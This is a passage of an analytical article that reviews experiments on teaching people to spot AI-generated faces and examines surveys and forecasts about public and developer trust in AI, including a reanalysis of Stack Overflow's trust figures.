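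Without the lesson, ordinary participants caught 31% of the synthetic faces. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.49, so they tended to find synthetic faces more convincing than real ones, and their response bias (c) was 0.34, so they leaned towards answering "real". With the lesson, they caught 51%, and both measures were close to zero. Super-recognisers' d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74 with the lesson, and they stopped leaning towards "real".

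Ordinary participants were therefore no longer misled, but they still couldn't tell the faces apart. A separate experiment with pairs of faces gave a similar result. Ordinary participants were right 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it, while super-recognisers were right 54% of the time without it and 64% with it.

Gray and colleagues recruited new people for the trained groups instead of assigning everyone at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the apparent benefit of training. Trained participants also took longer over each face, so part of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully. Among ordinary participants judging single faces, the typical time was 1.6 seconds without training and 3.0 seconds with it.

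In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 participants to take either a lesson (95 people) or a coffee break (89 people) halfway through the test. The lesson taught people to inspect a face region by region and look for common flaws. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in the trained group and 0.2 points in the other. After the lesson, the trained group scored 2.8 points higher than the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

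That small difference is the net result of two larger, opposite ones. Trained participants caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% for those who had a break, but they accepted 63% of the real photographs, compared with 78%. Calculated from these averages, d′ (the ability to tell fakes from real photographs) was 1.15 with the lesson and 0.99 without it, while c (response bias, where a negative value means a tendency to say "fake") was −0.24 and 0.29. The lesson mostly made people readier to say "fake".

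Rehman and colleagues' results also differed by generator. Trained participants caught 63% of the GAN faces, against 24% for the others, but almost everyone already caught the diffusion faces. d′, which also accounts for the extra false alarms, was much higher in the trained group for GAN faces (0.67 against 0.07) and slightly lower for diffusion faces (1.98 against 2.24). Guo and colleagues' general lesson similarly improved judgements of StyleGAN2 faces and worsened judgements in the SD3.5 group. But each of Rehman and colleagues' figures comes from only four synthetic images, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

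Some lessons barely help people spot fakes. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg tested three in 2023 with StyleGAN2 faces. According to Gray and colleagues, one group saw labelled fakes, another read advice about common flaws, and a third read the advice and got reminders during the test. None did significantly better than an untrained group. Guo and colleagues report average scores of 59.7% to 64.3% in this experiment, although Gray and colleagues report 51% for the untrained group. Knowing about a flaw may not help much without practice in finding it, so someone who has only heard that AI draws bad hands may have learned little that could later mislead them.

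A 2024 trial with 32 United States intelligence analysts seems at first to be an exception to this pattern. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points after a 30-minute lesson, mainly because the analysts accepted more real photographs as real. The lesson used 50 AI images and seven real photographs, and included a warning that real photographs can look odd too, for example because of compression.

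But the 9-point figure doesn't measure the effect of the lesson. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another set afterwards, and the other half judged the same sets in the opposite order. One group's accuracy rose by about 1 point and the other's by about 10. The 9-point figure is the difference between these gains, but both groups took the lesson, so the difference mainly reflects which set of images was harder. Averaging the gains gives a better estimate of the lesson's effect, about 5.5 points.

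The same correction changes which type of image showed the larger improvement. On average, accuracy rose by about 8 points for AI images and about 3 points for real photographs. This fits Kamali and colleagues' analysis, in which sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 and bias (c) moved slightly towards "fake". The lesson therefore probably improved the analysts' judgement, and it did so without making them reject more real photographs. The evidence that it helped mainly with real photographs is weak.

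The table compares the effects of these lessons. A negative change in c means that people became more inclined to answer "fake".

| Study | Participants | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Ordinary participants | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Gray and colleagues | Super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | American adults, first lesson | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Rehman and colleagues | Mostly students and young adults | +0.15 | −0.52 |
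| Kamali and colleagues | Intelligence analysts | +0.36 | −0.12 |

*Figures for single images. Those for Chen and colleagues and Rehman and colleagues are calculated from group averages.*

Calling more faces fake can help people who accept too many synthetic ones, as Gray and colleagues' untrained participants did in a test where half the faces were synthetic. Outside a laboratory, fakes may be much rarer. If only one picture in ten were fake and people judged pictures as they did in the study, Rehman and colleagues' trained participants would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had a coffee break. Training that raises scores when half the pictures are fake could therefore make people less accurate in everyday life.

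The analyst trial can't show what happens when a lesson goes out of date, because the lesson's examples and the test images came from the same generators (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion). The lesson drew on a guide from 2024, and by the time Kamali and colleagues published the results in 2026, chatbots were making images with different flaws.

The trial offers a little evidence that new lessons can replace old habits. After the lesson, the share of analysts' comments that mentioned anatomical flaws fell from 58% to 44%, while the share that mentioned implausible objects rose from 30% to 39%. These shifts could be due to chance, and many analysts commented only before the lesson.

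### Teaching something other than flaws

If flaws keep changing, it might be better to teach people something that stays useful longer. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, says lessons about sixth fingers and odd earrings have had limited success. In AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), she explains that AI has become too good and fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws anyway.

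In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to attend to their overall impression of a face instead. UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* lists six qualities the training covered, including symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable a face is. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. People's confidence matched their accuracy only after training, which makes this the best result for calibration among these experiments.

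Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may be a more durable guide because they reflect biases built into generative AI. This is plausible but unproven, since participants learned from and judged StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works for other AI faces. Overall impressions can also change between generators. Many SD3.5 and GPT-5 faces looked overly perfect, while Guo and colleagues' GAN faces did not.

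Which cues to ignore can also depend on the generator. The DISCERN-AI course teaches people to disregard smooth skin because it doesn't help them tell real faces from synthetic ones. That may be right for the faces in the course, but overly smooth skin is common in SD3.5 faces, so someone who had learned to ignore it would miss a useful clue.

A more radical reply is that people should stop inspecting pictures and instead check their provenance, meaning where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. A viewer can look for the original source, other photographs of the same event, or a digital label that records how the image was made. These checks don't depend on a generator's flaws, so they shouldn't go out of date when the flaws change. For example, a librarian can check a picture of a damaged bridge by phoning someone nearby, without knowing which generator might have made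 it.

Labels, however, can disappear when people screenshot, crop or repost an image, as Guo and colleagues point out. Suppose that half of the images someone sees are fake, that 20% of the fakes are still labelled as fake and that no real photographs are. An image without a label then has a 44% chance of being fake, only slightly below the original 50%. Anyone who takes a missing label as proof that an image is real makes the same mistake as someone who trusts a picture because the hands look normal.

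The evidence on teaching people to check sources is mixed, and much of it concerns news stories rather than images. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which found that the tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream news from false news. The effect faded, and the tips did not help people who rarely used social media. A search is useful only if it turns up something reliable, and Kamali and colleagues also cite research which found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it.

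Learning how generators work doesn't seem to be a good substitute for studying their flaws either. Chen and colleagues' participants improved after learning only how a generator combines features, but they caught 46% of StyleGAN2 faces across the whole experiment, compared with 54% for those who also studied flaws. Kamali and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel compared five short lessons on images from diffusion models and found that pointing out typical flaws worked best.

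Flaws are therefore worth teaching while generators still produce them, and provenance checks are most useful when people can't tell by looking whether an image is AI-generated. None of these experiments taught flaws to one group and provenance checks to another, then tested both on images from a newer generator, where provenance checks should have their greatest advantage.

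## Surveys, usage figures and public testimony

Most people form their picture of AI from their own use, other people and the news, rather than from experiments or lessons about its flaws. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla and an early member of OpenAI, argued that this had left many people with an outdated picture of AI.

Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes a post on X that describes "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to the post, many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their view of AI too much. They laughed at its invented facts, and at viral videos of its voice mode failing on simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Over the same period, according to the post, OpenAI's best paid coding model could work alone for an hour and restructure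 an entire program.

Karpathy also gave an explanation that doesn't depend on experience with earlier systems. Even people who pay $200 a month for the best models may notice little change, because the largest recent gains have come in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when software can check the result. Software can run tests on a program, but there is no equally clear test for good writing. Companies also earn more from technical work, so they put more effort into improving how models perform on it.

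If old experience is the problem, a sceptic who tries a current model should change her mind. But if uneven progress is the problem, the librarian could switch to the best model available, ask for the same summaries as before and fairly conclude that it is only somewhat better. She would be right about how useful AI is to her, though she might still be wrong about what it can do for programmers.

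Karpathy offered his view as an impression, without data. Axios went further than his post in its summary, writing that people let a single session with the free version define their view. He also described a lag of about a year, much shorter than the librarian's three years.

### Who has used recent systems

Nearly half of American adults now use AI chatbots, most often to look up information, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and more than 50 million of them pay, or roughly one in 18. Most users have therefore probably not tried its most capable paid models.

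But someone who used the free version this week has recent experience of a weaker product. She may be wrong about other chatbots even if her opinion of that one is accurate. Telling her that AI has improved since 2023 wouldn't help much, because she may have watched the free version improve. She would need to see what the paid systems can do.

The weekly count also leaves out people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and quit, although they fit Karpathy's description best. Quitting would keep them from learning about later improvements. The half of American adults who don't use chatbots includes both these people and those who never tried one, and the figure doesn't separate them.

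People who have never used AI can still have an outdated picture of it. Axios describes "doubters" who see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures. A video of a failure can circulate long after the developer has fixed the fault, so some doubters may know the old flaws only secondhand.

Media coverage can also make people expect too much. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that the public has heard from company blog posts, breathless reporting and experts' claims that true artificial intelligence has arrived. Someone who knows AI only through the news could be too sceptical or too impressed, depending on which stories they see.

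### Present failures and other objections

Doubters have a better defence in Mitchell's main argument, which is that language models still fail in puzzling ways even though they have improved. A model may solve an advanced problem and then fail at an easy one, or answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

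If failures like these are still common, a person who distrusts AI may be responding to recent experience with it. Mitchell also argues that benchmark scores rarely predict how well a system works in practice, partly because a model may have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. If so, a large rise in scores would be weak evidence that AI had become more useful for a doubter's own work.

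Several of her examples involve older models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These examples can't show how often the models of late 2026 fail in the same way. Her more general point is stronger, because models can improve on average without improving at a particular job. But people can draw the wrong conclusion from a current mistake as easily as from an old one, especially if they assume that AI that fails at an easy task can't do hard ones.

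Other critics object to AI for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. Axios calls them "resisters" and describes them as people who understand AI and want no part of it. Some workers with technical skills fear that AI will make them obsolete, which does not suggest that they underestimate it. Axios also cites Pew Research findings that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16% expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. A person could think AI is advancing too quickly and doubt that it will benefit society while having an accurate or even exaggerated idea of what it can do.

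Developers also have ethical objections to AI. In the *2024 Developer Survey* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 65% of those who answered a question about ethics chose missing or incorrect attribution of sources as one of the most important issues, and 36% chose energy demand. A more accurate model would not settle either complaint, so low approval of AI is a poor measure of distrust left over from earlier systems.

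### Developers' trust since 2023

Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools in 2023. Its results appear to show that trust has fallen since then, even though the systems have improved a great deal.

| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable towards AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | Similar to 2024 | Similar to 2024 |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% |
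| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | Question changed | Question changed |

*Data from Stack Overflow. Trust and distrust each add together two answers.*

Stack Overflow announced the fall in trust in a press release titled *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). But much of the fall may come from a change in who answered the question. In 2024, about 37,600 people said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question about trust, which suggests that Stack Overflow asked only users about trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), nearly everyone who answered the question about usage also answered the one about trust, and 21.5% of them didn't use AI.

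This could make a large difference. If every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, 42% of users would have trusted it and 31% distrusted it, almost the same as in 2024. That case is extreme, since some non-users were surely neutral. If 60% of non-users distrusted AI and 10% trusted it, 39% of users would have trusted it and 42% distrusted it. Users' trust would then have fallen by about 4 percentage points rather than 10, but their distrust would still have risen by more than 11.

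The fall in favourable views has the same weakness. The number of answers in 2024 roughly matches the number of people who used AI or planned to, while the 2025 figure includes the 16% who neither used AI nor planned to. If none of that 16% had a favourable view, about 71% of the others did, compared with 72% a year earlier. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers, so researchers could check whether views fell by comparing only AI users in both years.

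Stack Overflow's own accounts of the fall don't always agree with its data. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes a neutral option as new in 2025, but 27% of people chose a neutral answer in 2024. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29%, while the detailed results for the same year add up to 33%.

Stack Overflow changed the answers to its question about trust in AI for the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), so the results aren't directly comparable with the previous year's. The company reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% in 2025. The largest group, 48%, trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, and another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Many of these people might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions,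 and 12% didn't trust it for most work tasks.

The new answers are more useful in one way, because they show when people are willing to rely on AI. Trusting output that is easy to check is often sensible whether the model is good or bad. But the new answers can't show whether trust rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

The survey has also shrunk, from about 65,000 respondents in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of people now visit the site less for simple questions. If developers who are happy with AI's answers stop visiting, the remaining respondents will be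 more sceptical, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Overall trust also depends on the mix of countries surveyed. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If 5% of respondents had been from Germany instead of India, overall trust would have been 1.7 percentage points lower.

### Why trust can fall while AI improves

If trust among AI users really did fall between 2024 and 2025, bad experiences with older systems don't explain the fall very well. A bad experience in 2023 could keep a developer's trust low for years, but most of the drop should have come in 2023. Because so many people were new to AI, many may have had their first disappointment between the two surveys, which could have lowered the average. But they would have been disappointed with the systems of 2024 and 2025, so their distrust was not yet out of date.

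Developers may have learned more about AI's errors. In 2025, 66% said they had encountered AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. For example, a developer might have believed in 2024 that 90% of an AI's answers were right when only 70% were. If she believed a year later that 80% were right, and 80% were, she would trust the AI less than before but be perfectly calibrated.

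People may also give better systems harder work. For example, a developer might give an AI 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and see it succeed at 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or about 90 of the 100. If a new model succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, she might start giving it 50 of each. She would then see it succeed at only 79 of 100, although it is better at both kinds of task.

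Answers about complex tasks are consistent with this. In 2024, 36% of developers said AI tools handled complex tasks well and 43% said they handled them badly. In 2025, excluding those who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know, the figures were 36% and 48%. Developers' ratings had not improved despite a year of better models. They may have been slow to notice the improvement, but they may also have raised their standards or started counting harder tasks as "complex".

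People who use AI more tend to think better of it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view, compared with 62% of all respondents. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of 237 people, those who used AI more were less likely to call it overhyped and more likely to trust it over themselves. Using AI could correct outdated distrust, but people who like AI will also use it more. Trusting an agent over oneself could also be over-reliance, but the second survey didn't test whether that trust was warranted.

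Asking people how they have changed gives slightly more direct evidence. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of developers said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted the tools, while 14.5% said it had fallen. So poor early tools did not stop most of these developers from relying on AI more later. But a survey of people who use AI tools will tend to miss those who gave up, who are the most likely to have kept a low opinion.

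### Forecasts that were too low

People who judge AI by its past versions might also expect too little of future ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

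Some of the misses were very large. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

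This is good evidence that most groups expected too little progress, but it doesn't show that bad early experiences were the reason. A forecaster could know exactly how good today's systems are and still misjudge how fast they will improve. The researchers in the 2024 survey had all published at leading conferences, so their experience of AI went well beyond briefly trying a free chatbot.

Todd attributes his own errors to two other causes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal amount of further progress takes it to about 8%, but someone who expects another two-point rise will predict only 6%. People can make this mistake without having seen an AI fail. Todd says that he had corrected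 both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

The forecasts also cover the same 18-month period. Progress in mathematics, coding and revenue depended on the same fast-improving models, so underestimating how quickly those models would improve may explain many of the wrong forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

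Old impressions may still have contributed. Someone who thinks current AI is as weak as last year's will start her forecast too low even if she gets the rate of progress right. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to estimate AI's current score before next year's, which would separate a wrong starting point from a wrong trend.

### A survey of last use and current beliefs

To test Karpathy's claim, a survey would need to record both how capable people think current AI systems are and either when they last used AI or which model they used. None of the surveys described here does this, though one may exist elsewhere. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a survey of 163 people in Finland that included a question about whether their trust had changed since they started using generative AI. The question captures change within each person, but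 it relies on memory and doesn't compare the person's trust with how well any model performs.

A better survey could show people a set of tasks and ask how many a leading current model would complete correctly. Researchers could then run the model on the same tasks. The survey would also ask which product people last used, when, whether they paid for it and what they used it for. If Karpathy's first explanation is right, people who last used a free chatbot in 2024 or 2025 should underestimate current models more than recent users of paid chatbots. If his second is right, recent users should underestimate AI mainly in technical work they don't do themselves.

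People who have never used AI would be an important comparison group. If they underestimate current models as much as people who quit early, bad personal experience is probably not the main cause. If the early quitters underestimate them more, that would support Karpathy's view, although people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to quit. Surveying the same people again after a month with a current model would help, particularly if researchers assigned access at random.
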